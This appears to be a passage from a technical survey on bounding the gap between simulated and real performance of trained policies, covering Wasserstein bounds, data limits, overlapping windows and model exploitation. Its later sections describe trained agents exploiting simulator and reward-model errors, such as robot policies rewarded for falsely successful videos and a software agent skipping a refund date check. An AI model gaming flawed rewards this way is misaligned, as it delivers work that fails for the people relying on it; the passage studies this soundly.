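Acciaio and colleagues take a different route and bound AW by ordinary Wasserstein distance, for which statisticians have more tools. If both path laws have densities with k integrable derivatives and the paths are bounded, then

AW₁ ≤ constant × W₁^(k/(k+1)).

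The proof uses total variation as an intermediate step. It shows that the previous section's multiplier, 2T − 1, is the smallest that bounds the adapted version of total variation by the ordinary one for all laws. The exponent k/(k+1) is also the best possible.

They then estimate the real density from N paths and derive a rate that improves with k. For ten assets, twelve months and 860 paths, leaving out the constants, the results are:

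| Derivatives k | Bound on AW₁ when W₁ = 0.01 | Factor with 860 paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.973 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.124 |

A density in 120 dimensions would need roughly a hundred derivatives for 860 paths to give a useful estimate. From k = 3 onwards, the estimator's printed definition also requires a non-negative smoothing function whose second moments are zero, and no such function exists. A smoothing function that takes negative values could meet the moment condition, but it might produce negative probabilities, which would need correcting before AW is well defined.

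The bound becomes a confidence limit only if the total size of the real density's derivatives has a known maximum. A leak makes these derivatives very large, because the density must change sharply between nearly equal histories. Assuming such a maximum therefore excludes much of what the certificate was meant to detect, as well as the market with three shared shocks.

The developer also has to estimate W₁. *Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation* (Kato and Wang, 2026) shows how the difficulty depends on the true distance, and finds that estimates can converge faster when that distance stays well above zero. This is more useful for rejecting a bad simulator than for certifying a good one, because a good simulator's distance is close to zero.

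### A fair coin and a billion cells

Every confidence limit on the unsmoothed distance so far depends on some regularity of the real process. A simple pair of processes shows that better proofs can't remove this dependence.

Let X₁ be uniform between 0 and 1. In process A, a fair coin toss sets X₂ to +1 or −1. Process B divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a billion equal cells. A separate coin toss fixes the sign of each cell in advance, and X₂ is always the sign of the cell that contains X₁.

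A sample of 1,000 paths contains about 500,000 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a cell, so the chance that at least one pair does is about 0.0005. If none do, every sign in the sample comes from its own coin toss, as in process A, and someone who doesn't already know the signs can't tell which process produced the data.

The two processes are nevertheless far apart for a decision-maker. After any X₁, X₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in A, while in B it is fully determined by X₁. Matching these forecasts means moving half the probability by 2, so AW₁ is 1. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is typically below 0.0001, because a cell with the opposite sign is always close by. Someone who bets between −1 and 1 on X₂ after seeing X₁ earns 0 on average in A, but can earn 1 in B if they know the signs.

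Suppose the simulator is A, and a method computes an upper limit on AW₁ from 1,000 real paths that is right at least 95% of the time for every possible real process. If the real process is B, the limit must be 1 or more in at least 95% of samples. If the real process is A, the samples look almost the same, so the limit must be 1 or more in at least 94.95% of them, even though the simulator is perfect and the true distance is zero. More data doesn't fix this, because for any number of paths N there is a version of B with far more than N² cells.

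*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) gives a closely related result on confidence intervals for the average outcome given an input, here the average of X₂ given X₁. If the input takes M equally likely values, intervals that are valid without further assumptions can shrink towards zero only if M is well below N². With N = 1,000 observations, the threshold is about a million. Below it, the few inputs that appear twice in the data carry enough information, even if most inputs never appear. Knowing the input's distribution exactly doesn't change the lower limit on the intervals' length. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) had already shown that the length can't go to zero for two-valued outcomes, such as the coin's, when the input is continuous.

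A Lipschitz assumption on the kernel rules out process B if the permitted constant is below about two billion, because neighbouring cells with opposite signs are a billionth apart and their forecasts differ by 2. But we can't use the data to choose that constant. Lee and Barber recall a similar standard result that if we know how smooth the true relationship is, we can build intervals that shrink at a rate matching that smoothness, but no method achieves this when the smoothness is unknown.

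The coin example still allows weaker conclusions. Data can expose a particular fault but can't exclude every large one. For example, if the simulator has a fair coin and the real X₂ is positive in 80% of the cases where X₁ is above 0.5, counting will reveal the difference. A lower bound on the earnings of one fixed policy is also still possible, because it depends on ordinary Wasserstein distance, in which A and B are close. A policy that changes gradually with X₁ earns almost the same in both. Near-optimality can't be guaranteed, because a much better policy exists in process B and the sample gives no evidence of it.

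### Overlapping windows

The theorems on grids, blurring and smooth densities assume N independent paths from the same law. A robot that returns to its starting position after every trial may come close to meeting this assumption, but a market's history gives only one path.

Aghapour and colleagues train on 860 thirteen-month windows, and each window shares twelve months with the next. The 872-month record contains only 72 separate years.

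The overlap matters even if the monthly returns are independent. Suppose their standard deviation is 5%, and we estimate the average annual return from 860 overlapping years, taking each year's return as the sum of its monthly returns. Treating the years as independent gives a standard error of 5 × √12 / √860 ≈ 0.6 percentage points. But the estimate is essentially twelve times the average monthly return over 872 months, so its standard error is 12 × 5 / √872 ≈ 2.0 points, about 3.4 times as large.

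Bootstrapping overlapping windows as if they were independent is the same kind of mistake, and the resulting 95% limit may hold far less than 95% of the time. Using only the 72 separate years avoids the overlap but makes a limit that shrinks like N^(−1/2) about 3.5 times larger. Even separate years aren't fully independent if turbulent periods last for several years. Resampling long blocks of months is a common remedy for dependent data, but Wang's theorem doesn't cover it.

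Some guarantees hold for a single record. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) covers processes that are stationary, meaning that their law doesn't change over time, and ergodic, meaning that long-run frequencies in one record match the true probabilities. For these processes, replacing probabilities with observed frequencies gives a consistent estimate of the "distributional distance", which compares how often two processes produce each pattern in a list. This distance is weaker than AW, and consistency means only that the error approaches zero as the record grows, while a certificate requires a bound on the error after 872 months.

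### When the process changes

A confidence limit from past data concerns the process that produced those data. If P₀ is that process and P₁ is the one at deployment, then

AW(P₁, Q) ≤ AW(P₁, P₀) + AW(P₀, Q).

All the methods above estimate the second term. There are no data from P₁ at the time of the decision, so the first term has to be assumed.

Small changes in the process can make the distance large. If the average monthly return on one asset falls by 0.5 percentage points and nothing else changes, AW₁ between the old and new processes is 12 × 0.5 = 6 points over a year. The change is also hard to detect afterwards, because with a monthly standard deviation of 5%, ten years of new data determine the average monthly return only to within about 0.9 points either way at 95% confidence. A longer history reduces the estimation error but includes periods that may resemble the future less.

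A developer who wants to check whether the kernel changed between two past periods must compare two unknown conditional laws. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves a limit on such comparisons. If the histories are continuous, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the two laws, detects any given change at most 5% of the time. This holds even when each period supplies independent observations. The tests the paper proposes need extra assumptions, for instance that we can accurately estimate how much more common each history was in one period than in the other.

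A certificate can at least give its allowance for change in the units of AW, so that a sceptic can see how much it loosens the error bound. In the earlier autoregressive example, the investor might allow the real coefficient to drift from 0.5 to as low as 0.45 after the data end. That adds 0.05 to the limit on AW₂ and about 0.07 to the possible difference between the optimal values, as much as the simulator's original error did.

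## When actions change the environment

The theorems so far compare one real law of paths with one simulated law. In a controlled environment, such as a robot, a game or a market that reacts to orders, each policy φ has its own real law P^φ and simulated law Q^φ.

Suppose a fund sells ten shares a month for ten months. The price starts at 100 and has no trend when the fund isn't trading, but each share sold lowers the price in all later months by 0.1. The fund fitted its simulator to a period when it wasn't trading, and the simulator reproduces those prices perfectly, so AW between recorded and simulated paths is zero. In the simulator, the fund receives 10,000 on average for its shares. In reality, each month's sales lower the price by 1, so the fund sells at an average price of 95.5 and receives 9,550 on average. The zero distance applies only to the policy of not trading.

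We could instead require P^φ and Q^φ to be close for every policy φ. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) consider this infeasible when the state space is large or continuous. Most of the theory instead works with kernels, which give the law of the next state for each current state and action. If the state x contains everything relevant to the next step, it is enough that the real kernel P(·|x, a) and the simulated kernel Q(·|x, a) are close at every state x and action a that matter.

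### When the equations are known

In some problems, the developer doesn't need to learn how actions affect the environment. In the portfolio problem, actions change only the investor's wealth, through a known equation, so only the prices need a model. If trades also moved prices (market impact), the developer would have to learn controlled kernels, as Aghapour and colleagues note.

In a warehouse without such feedback, tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus the demand, so a model of demand is enough to test any ordering policy. If unmet demand carries over and each unit of stock or backlog costs 1 a day, the cost is convex in the orders, and the general theorem of Pflug and Pichler applies to the demand process. Over 50 days the theorem's constant is 50, because one extra unit of demand on the first day changes the stock on every day. But if empty shelves drive customers away,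 the orders affect the distribution of demand and the theorem no longer applies.

*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) studies this case in general. The next state is a known function f of the state, the action and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution, which the developer estimates from n observed values. At every state and action, the W₁ error of the resulting kernel is at most the W₁ error of the estimated distribution times the Lipschitz constant of f in the disturbance.

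For disturbances with d > 2 components and light enough tails, this route gives an expected loss that shrinks like n^(−1/d). A second theorem improves the rate to n^(−1/2) for discounted costs, where each step's cost counts β times as much as the one before. It assumes bounded states and actions and an f that is Lipschitz in both. The rate improves because the proof needs accurate averages of only one function of the next state, the optimal cost from there on, whereas W₁ covers every Lipschitz function. With ten components and 860 observations, n^(−1/d) is 0.51 and n^(−1/2) is 0.034.

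The constants are still large. In an example with β = 0.95, costs between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, and an f with Lipschitz constant 0.9, the total discounted cost can't exceed 20. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, its bound on the expected loss falls below 2 only after about 25 million observations.

The model of Yang and colleagues also belongs here. It has two sources of randomness. In a power system, for example, the weather is exogenous and may depend on its own past, while losses in transmission and charging are "endogenous" and independent from one stage to the next. Decisions change the state but not the distribution of either disturbance, and the function that produces the next state is given. The stability bounds account for errors in the distribution of the endogenous disturbances by summing W₁ distances over the stages.

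The requirement becomes much stricter when the developer also has to learn the equation. Zhou and colleagues analyse a system in which the next state is an unknown function of the state and action, plus noise. Their bound gains a term proportional to the fitted function's largest error over all states and actions. If a robot arm's model is excellent in the middle of the arm's range but poor at the limits of its joints, the error at those limits determines the size of this term.

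### From one-step errors to lost reward

Suppose an episode starts in a known state and has 50 transitions, with a reward after each. The reward function is known, and the same policy φ runs in the real environment and in the simulator. Let V(y) be the expected remaining reward from state y when φ runs in the simulator.

Imagine running φ in the real environment for some number of steps and then continuing in the simulator from the state it has reached. If we switch at the start, the expected reward is V(Q, φ), and if we never switch, it is V(P, φ). Moving the switch one step later changes the law of a single transition. Adding up these changes gives the simulation lemma:

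V(P, φ) − V(Q, φ) = Σ E[ mean of V under P(·|x, a) − mean of V under Q(·|x, a) ],

where the sum runs over the 50 transitions and x and a are the state and action that φ reaches **in reality**. Errors at states that φ never reaches do not appear. (Exchanging P and Q gives a version that averages over simulated states, which the developer can generate, but V is then the unknown real value.)

If each reward lies between 0 and R and m rewards are still to come, V lies between 0 and mR. A total variation error of δ in every kernel therefore changes the value by at most

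(1 + 2 + … + 50) · R · δ = 1,275 · R · δ.

The total reward is at most 50R, so the bound is vacuous once δ exceeds about 0.04. For discounted rewards, Dann and colleagues give the corresponding bound as R · δ/(1 − β)².

The Wasserstein version needs V to be Lipschitz. Suppose the reward under φ has Lipschitz constant L in the state, and moving the current state by one unit moves the law of the next simulated state by at most K units in W₁. With m rewards still to come, V then has constant L · (1 + K + … + K^(m−1)), because a difference in today's state affects today's reward and, multiplied by K each time, all later ones. A W₁ error of δ costs at most this constant times δ:

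| K | One error, 50 rewards to come | An error at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 · Lδ | 410 · Lδ |
| 1 | 50 · Lδ | 1,275 · Lδ |
| 1.1 | 1,160 · Lδ | 12,300 · Lδ |

The policy can change K. Suppose the next state is 1.1x + a + noise, like a pole that tips further over unless someone pushes it back. With the action held fixed, K is 1.1. The policy a = −0.2x makes the next state 0.9x + noise, so K is 0.9 and a single error lowers the total reward by at most 10 · Lδ instead of 1,160 · Lδ. L must now include the effect of the changing action on the reward. K and L depend only on the simulator and the chosen policy, so the developer can bound them before deployment, but δ also depends on the unknown environment.

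### A policy designed for the wrong model

A policy that switches abruptly between actions can make V jump, and then the Wasserstein argument fails. Zhou and colleagues avoid this for a policy that is optimal in the simulator. Its V at each state is the highest value of any action, so if the value of each action has the same Lipschitz constant, V has that constant too and doesn't jump where the policy switches. The constant K must now hold with the action fixed, so in the pole example it is 1.1 again.

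They call a decision process Wasserstein regular if the cost has a Lipschitz constant L in the state, the kernel has a constant K for each fixed action, and βK is below 1. Let δ be the largest W₁ distance between the real and simulated kernels over **all** states and actions. If the cost function is known and both processes are regular with the same constants, the simulator's best policy costs at most

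2β · L · δ / ( (1 − β)(1 − βK) )

more in reality than the best real policy. With β = 0.95, L = 1 and K = 0.9 this is 262 · δ. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the total is at most 20, and guaranteeing a loss of 2 or less requires a kernel error below 0.008 everywhere. If only the real process is regular, the guarantee is 20 times weaker. Another version requires a Lipschitz constant only for the simulator's optimal value, which suits a certificate better because it doesn't require knowing how smooth the real process is.

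The theorem requires the simulator to have nearly the right kernel even at states it never generates, and the policy to be optimal from those states too. It is therefore consistent with the earlier example, which it excludes, of the rule that sold short at the wrong moment because the real price first fell slightly. In that simulator the price never falls first, so training gave the rule no reason to act sensibly after a fall.

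Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact optimum. If the trained policy is within ε of the simulated optimum from every state, this gap adds at most ε/(1 − β) to the loss by the simulation lemma, or 20ε in the example. A good average score from the usual starting states doesn't show that the policy is within ε from every state.

If the states are bounded and K is below 1, the bound for average cost per step over an unlimited horizon is 2Lδ/(1 − K). With K = 0.9, the loss is at most 20Lδ per step, however long the policy runs. A long horizon is therefore not a problem in itself if the effects of old errors fade quickly enough.

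Zhou and colleagues also bound the amount of data required. They divide the state space into M cells, choose actions at random, and count how often each action leads from one cell to another. For a d-dimensional state, the discretisation error shrinks like M^(−1/d). The number of transitions needed to match that error grows roughly like M^(2+2/d) on a single trajectory, or like M^(1+2/d) if an experimenter can restart the system in any cell.

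| State dimension | Extra data to halve the bound, one trajectory | With restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 4.2 million times | 4,096 times |

The single-trajectory rate assumes that random actions visit all the cells about equally often and that averages along the trajectory converge quickly. A robot that falls over after three random movements would violate the first assumption. These theorems also bound the average loss over possible data sets, so a certificate with a stated probability of error would require a further step.

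### Measuring states by their consequences

The bounds above measure errors in units of the state and convert them into reward. A bisimulation metric uses units of reward from the start. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state s of one process and a state s′ of another by

D(s, s′) = the largest value over actions of [ difference in reward + β · (transport cost between the next-state laws) ],

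where the cost of matching two next states is D itself. The definition is circular, but we can start with D = 0 everywhere and apply it repeatedly until the numbers settle. It resembles the backward recursion for AW between scenario trees, with an extra maximum over actions. The two processes may have different states, so a developer can compare a detailed robot with a simulator that tracks only a few of its joints.

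The optimal values at s and s′ differ by at most D(s, s′), with no separate Lipschitz constant. For a transferred policy, Tao and colleagues prove that

real loss ≤ 2/(1 − β) · (largest D between matched states) + (1 + β)/(1 − β) · (loss in the simulator).

Both losses are worst cases over all starting states. At β = 0.9, the multipliers are 20 and 19. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10, so the bound is vacuous once the largest D reaches 0.5.

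In tests on randomly generated processes with 20 states and five actions, the bound stayed above the true loss, while an earlier similarity measure did not. Tao and colleagues knew both processes in these tests. For unknown kernels, they give a sample size that grows like 1/(1 − β)⁴. Even with only 20 states, their formula requires about 2.4 billion samples for each state-action pair to keep the estimation error in D below 0.05 and its contribution to the loss below 1. Their derivation controls one transition probability at a time, and covering all 2,000 at once would roughly triple the number of samples. They also point out that most of their bounds become infinite as β approaches 1.

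### Small errors on average

Developers usually measure a simulator's error on logged data. Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running it at normal speed earns 1 per step and never breaks it. Running it fast earns 2 per step, but each fast step has a 50% chance of breaking it. A broken machine earns nothing and has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step. The simulator is correct except that its machine never breaks.

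The operator who produced the logs ran the machine fast only 1% of the time that it was working. The simulator's average total variation error on those logs is about 0.005, so it looks very accurate. The policy trained in the simulator always runs the machine fast, which earns 2 per step there. In the real environment, this policy keeps the machine working only a third of the time and earns 0.67 per step, less than the 1 it would earn at normal speed.

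The simulation lemma accounts for the whole gap. The new policy makes a fast step a third of the time, the simulator's breakdown probability is wrong by 0.5, and a breakdown costs four steps of earning 2, so

gap = 1/3 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.33 per step.

The same calculation with the logged frequencies gives 0.04. The two results differ by a factor of 34 because fast steps are 34 times as common under the new policy as in the logs.

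Dann and colleagues build this factor into their bounds as a coverage constant κ. If no policy of interest reaches any state and action more than κ times as often as the data do, then

value gap ≤ β · L · κ · (average W₁ error on the data),

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the value functions of all these policies in the simulator. They count a policy's visits over its whole discounted future, which adds up to 1/(1 − β) visits. So κ is at least 100 when β = 0.99, even if the data match the policy perfectly. If the logs contain no fast steps at all, κ is infinite. More logs from the same operator wouldn't help, and a developer who can't experiment has to restrict the policy instead, as a later section explains.

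The constant κ must cover the best policy in the real environment as well as the trained one, because a near-optimality guarantee compares the two. The best policy may rely on states that nobody has recorded.

### Collecting data where the simulator is weak

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against the policies that expose its errors. Their ideal simulator minimises the largest gap between real and simulated value over all policies of interest. Searching through every policy takes too much computation, so they train a second network, the critic, to tell real transitions from simulated ones. If the critic can represent every function with Lipschitz constant 1, its best score at a state and action equals the W₁ error there.

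The method then repeats three steps:

1. Train the critic on real and simulated transitions.
2. Update the simulator to reduce the critic's score.
3. Collect new real data where the score is high.

An "Error-MDP" can guide data collection. It is a decision problem with the real dynamics in which the reward is the simulator's W₁ error. An agent trained on it learns to reach states where errors accumulate. The largest value gap is provably at most β · L times the best value attainable in this problem.

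They call this a duality, but the inequality holds in only one direction, and large errors may be harmless. Their example is a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static still predicts every policy's value perfectly. But its W₁ error is large wherever the screen is visible, so an agent rewarded for that error would watch the television.

Two theorems cover the repeated procedure. The first bounds the value gap of the average of all simulators trained so far by β · L · κ times the sum of the critic's average score and its approximation error. It assumes that the data in every round cover all policies of interest with the same κ, which is what the procedure is supposed to achieve. The second shows that a regularised version of the game between simulator and data collector approaches an equilibrium if both players' average regret (their shortfall against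 the best fixed choice in hindsight) goes to zero. The game is convex in the simulator's kernel but generally not in a neural network's weights, so ordinary training is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

The first set of experiments used five simulated control tasks with 3 to 23 state variables. The initial data under-represented regions with abrupt dynamics, such as contact with the ground. In those regions, a simulator trained by ordinary prediction had 1.55 to 2.20 times the prediction error of the new method. On the pendulum, the new method's error there was 0.081, compared with 0.178 for the ordinary simulator, but its average error over all states was higher, at 0.076 compared with 0.055. The ordinary simulator had only the biased initial data, while the new method collected more, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from the training method or the additional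 data.

A second experiment is more informative about transfer. Dann and colleagues gave each method one million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a physics simulation, to build a simulator. They then trained a new policy only in that simulator and tested it in the real environment. The comparison method collected data with a reward-seeking policy and fitted its simulator by maximum likelihood. Across four tasks with five runs each, policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best attainable reward. Policies trained in the comparison method's simulators failed to achieve meaningful performance on three of the four tasks, including the pendulum.

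These scores come from testing the policies in the target environment, and the researchers did not calculate a lower bound on them in advance. The method also needs to try risky actions there while it is still learning. Such actions do little harm with a simulated pendulum, but a fund would have to make large trades to find out how far they move the price.

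## When the optimiser exploits the simulator's errors

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 policies in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. All of them have the same value in the real environment, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Although the simulator is unbiased, the chosen policy's score is too high by about 0.16 on average, because the policy with the most favourable error gets the highest score. With ten policies the average excess is about 0.08, and with a million it is about 0.24.

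Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores. It raises the simulated score however it can, whether by improving decisions or by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. In model exploitation, a policy scores well because of those mistakes and does worse in reality. The figures above don't apply exactly to reinforcement learning, because similar policies have similar errors.

Running the best-scoring policy on fresh simulated paths removes only the part of the excess that is due to luck in the sampled paths. If the simulator's kernels are wrong, the fresh paths contain the same error.

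Policies usually differ in real value too, so the search also finds some real improvement. If the real values have standard deviation s, the expected share of the winner's lead that comes from error is 0.05²/(0.05² + s²), which is half when s = 0.05 and 96% when s = 0.01. Early in training, the candidates differ a lot in real value and most of the gain is real, but once they are nearly equal, further search mostly selects policies that the simulator overrates.

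### Which guarantees survive a search

A bound that covers every policy in a class also covers the one the optimiser selects. If real and simulated values differ by at most 0.1 for all policies with a Lipschitz constant below 2, the simulated value of the best of a million such policies is off by at most 0.1. The bound's 5% chance of error is the chance that the recorded data were unrepresentative, and it stays the same however many policies the developer trains. If the developer instead computes a separate 95% limit for each of 1,000 policies, about 50 of the limits will be wrong, and the search may well pick one of those policies.

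A small average error gives no such protection, because training changes which states the policy visits. The previous section's simulated machine, which never broke down, is an example. Testing an earlier policy on the real machine wouldn't have helped either. That policy ran the machine at normal speed, which earns the same in the simulator and in reality, so the test would have matched the prediction exactly.

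An estimated distance can also be misleading. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) improves a robot simulator that generates video. It trains a critic network to score recorded videos above generated ones, and uses the gap between the average scores to estimate the Wasserstein distance. If the critic misses a difference, the estimate is too low. The method then adjusts the simulator to reduce the estimate, which favours errors that the critic misses. This is a sensible way to train a simulator, but a low final estimate is not an upper bound on the distance. The method also estimates the ordinary Wasserstein distance between whole videos, not the adapted one.

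### Why inversions are hard to avoid

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by comparing how the two laws rank policies. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies φ and ψ such that

V(P, φ) > V(P, ψ) but V(Q, ψ) > V(Q, φ).

We call such a pair an inversion. The definition concerns near-optimality, not the accuracy of the predicted score. In the first section's table of funds, the simulator that overestimated both funds has no inversion, although its prediction was wrong by 5 points. The simulator that underestimated fund B has one, although the investor earned exactly what it predicted.

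The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, and a set of policies that includes at least one that can take every action, along with all policies whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that one's. If neither law gives every policy the same value, then the simulator either ranks the policies exactly as reality does, including ties, or contains an inversion.

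Much of this follows from the definition, because a pair of policies on which the two rankings disagree is an inversion unless one ranking ties them. The theorem also rules out the case where the rankings disagree only over ties. For example, a simulator can't give equal scores to some policies that perform differently in reality and rank all the others correctly.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. With finitely many states, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it has a gradient, the direction in which the value rises fastest. If the real and simulated gradients point in different directions, some small change raises the simulated value and lowers the real one, so the original and changed policies form an inversion. If the gradients point the same way throughout the set, each value is an increasing function of the other, and the rankings are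 identical.

Restricting the policies rarely helps. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic ones. It also applies to the set of policies below a given Lipschitz constant, because small changes to a policy that acts completely at random stay below it. For a finite list of policies, whether the restriction helps depends on the task. The paper describes a task and three policies that every simulator ranks correctly, however wrong its kernels are, because one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third always earns an amount in between.

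An inversion can be harmless. Suppose a policy is a single number θ, with real value −θ² and simulated value −(θ − 0.1)². Training that starts at θ = −1 improves both values until θ reaches 0. Moving θ from 0 to 0.1 then raises the simulated value by 0.01 and lowers the real one by 0.01. The simulator is exploitable, but training in it still improves the real value from −1 to −0.01.

### How large an inversion can be

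To separate small inversions from serious ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. An inversion counts only if φ is better by more than ε in reality and ψ is better by more than ε in the simulator. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation error of the kernel at any state and action. With discount factor β, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − β), which is also the highest possible total reward. No inversion exceeds the tolerance, for any set of policies, if

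h ≤ ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

The right-hand side is the "safe horizon". With a tolerance of 1, a kernel error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold.

The formula comes from a sharp version of the simulation lemma, by which the real and simulated values of any policy differ by at most

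B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1) · δ).

If one policy's value is more than ε higher than another's under one law and more than ε lower under the other law, the errors in the two policies' values add up to more than 2ε. At least one of those errors is then above ε, which is impossible if B is at most ε.

A small example reaches the limit. A worker earns 1 per step until a fall, after which she earns nothing. In reality, action a is safe and action b causes a fall with probability 0.01. The simulator swaps the two actions, so the trained policy always picks b. With an effective horizon of 11, this policy earns 11 in the simulator and 10 in reality. With a horizon of 101, it earns 101 in the simulator and 50.5 in reality, because the same one-step error compounds over more steps.

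The inversion theorem is therefore compatible with the value bounds in the earlier sections. Inversions nearly always exist, but if the value error of every policy in a class is at most B, the simulator's best policy is within 2B of the best real policy in that class. If one policy in the class leads another by more than 2B in the simulator, it is also better in reality. In the autoregressive example with a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, B is 0.116, so a simulated lead must exceed about 0.23 to guarantee that the leading policy is better in reality. A smaller lead, such as an improvement of 0.01 late in training, could be an inversion.

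The safe horizon is of little use for a robot. If the real next position is 1.000 and the simulator always gives 1.001, the total variation error is 1, so the safe horizon at tolerance 1 is only 2.

### Robots trained in generated video

Researchers described policies as exploiting a model's errors as early as the 1990s. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, "model exploitation" became a set phrase after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019.

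Exploitable errors arise easily in learned models of mazes. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained models on 500 recorded moves each, in mazes from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 cells. The models predicted between 84% and 88% of moves correctly. A single wrong prediction, such as a move through a wall, can mislead a planner that searches for the shortest route. In the paper's illustration, an imagined route passes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. The researchers measured the accuracy of the models' predictions, not the rewards of policies trained in them.

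In robotics, the learned simulator is now often a video generator. It takes a camera image and the robot's next movements and generates the frames that follow. The policy uses those frames to choose its next movements, and another network classifies the finished video as a success or failure at the task.

Learned simulators commonly show an action succeeding when it would actually fail. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a grasp that works in the generated video but fails on the robot. In an example from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), the generated video shows a robot lifting a cup and emptying it, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in a physics simulator, the robot never picked the cup up.

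Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *World Models Dream of Success*. They changed the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran the changed actions in LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks in a physics simulator, to see which failed. On one group of tasks, a published world model gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of 484 failures and about 70% of 1,196 successes. Its values were no better than chance at separating the two. On a physical arm, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure in 27 of 30 failed attempts.

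A simulator with this fault rewards actions that fail. The effect is strongest for weak policies, which fail most often. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates in generated videos with those in a physics simulator, for 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The line fitted to its baseline model's results gives an apparent success rate of 9% for a policy that never succeeds and 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The baseline model therefore shrinks the apparent gap between good and weak policies.

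Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a policy meets situations outside the simulator's data. They took a fixed policy for putting a bowl on a plate and moved the bowl's starting position by about 8 cm. They ran the policy 25 times from each set of positions, with LIBERO's physics standing in for reality:

| Task and bowl position | Actual success | Original video simulator | After training with the critic |
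|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, shifted | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, shifted | 68% | 88% | 76% |

On the first task, the original simulator's estimate was slightly too low for familiar positions and far too high for the shifted ones. With 25 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's true success rate from the shifted positions is about 11%. Reinforcement learning from those positions would have rewarded whatever the policy did in the 36% of attempts that falsely succeeded in the simulator. The researchers moved the bowl in this test, but a policy can also reach unfamiliar states through its own actions during training.

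These comparisons used policies that the researchers had not optimised against the simulator under test. To test the effect of optimisation, Liu and colleagues trained a policy inside each simulator and sampled 512 attempts at the start, after 25 rounds and after 50. They replayed the same actions in LIBERO and compared the outcomes with the rewards the policy had received in training. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights successes and failures equally. Agreement rose from 63% to 68% and then 80% in the original simulator, and from 70% to 73% and then 86% in the improved one.

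If exploitation had dominated, agreement should have fallen. But this result comes from one task and one training run, and the mix of attempts changed as the policy improved. Agreement also counts false successes and missed successes together, so it could rise even while false successes made up more of the remaining errors.

On a physical robot, the success rate over four tasks was 31% before reinforcement learning, 39% after training in the original simulator and 51% after training in the improved one. The simulators for each task were trained on 80 recorded attempts, and each policy had 50 trials per task. Training in the original, faulty simulator still helped, but it raised the success rate less than half as much as training in the improved one.

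Jiang and colleagues found a clearer failure on long tasks. They gave each method 2,500 recorded attempts per group of LIBERO tasks and started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task. An earlier method, which trains entirely inside a video simulator, raised average success from 40.5% to 50.9%, but success on the long tasks stayed at 13.8%. *WoVR* makes the simulator more stable, starts many imagined attempts close to the critical moments, and updates the simulator once with data from the improved policy. It reached 69.5% on average and 35.8% on the long tasks. Jiang and colleagues note that they have no bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy in the real environment.

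An optimiser can also exploit errors in the network that judges success. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video generators to score highly on existing reward models. In some of the generated videos, blur or shadows hid physical defects, and others had fewer mistakes because hardly anything moved. One video with hidden defects scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. The optimiser was changing the video generator rather than a robot policy, but a policy trained on such rewards could exploit the same errors.

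### Environments simulated by language models

A language model can simulate the environment for software agents. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), the model receives the interaction history, a description of the available tools, a reference example and the required reply format, then writes what the real system might have returned. An agent can learn from these replies by reinforcement learning without using the real system.

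Suppose a real booking system refuses refunds after 30 days, but the language model simulating it approves every well-formed request. An agent that skips the date check finishes sooner and still gets the full reward in training. In the real system, its late requests fail. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes this kind of training as optimising against corrupted reward signals. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that factual errors and contradictions in synthetic environments can teach agents policies that fail in real ones.

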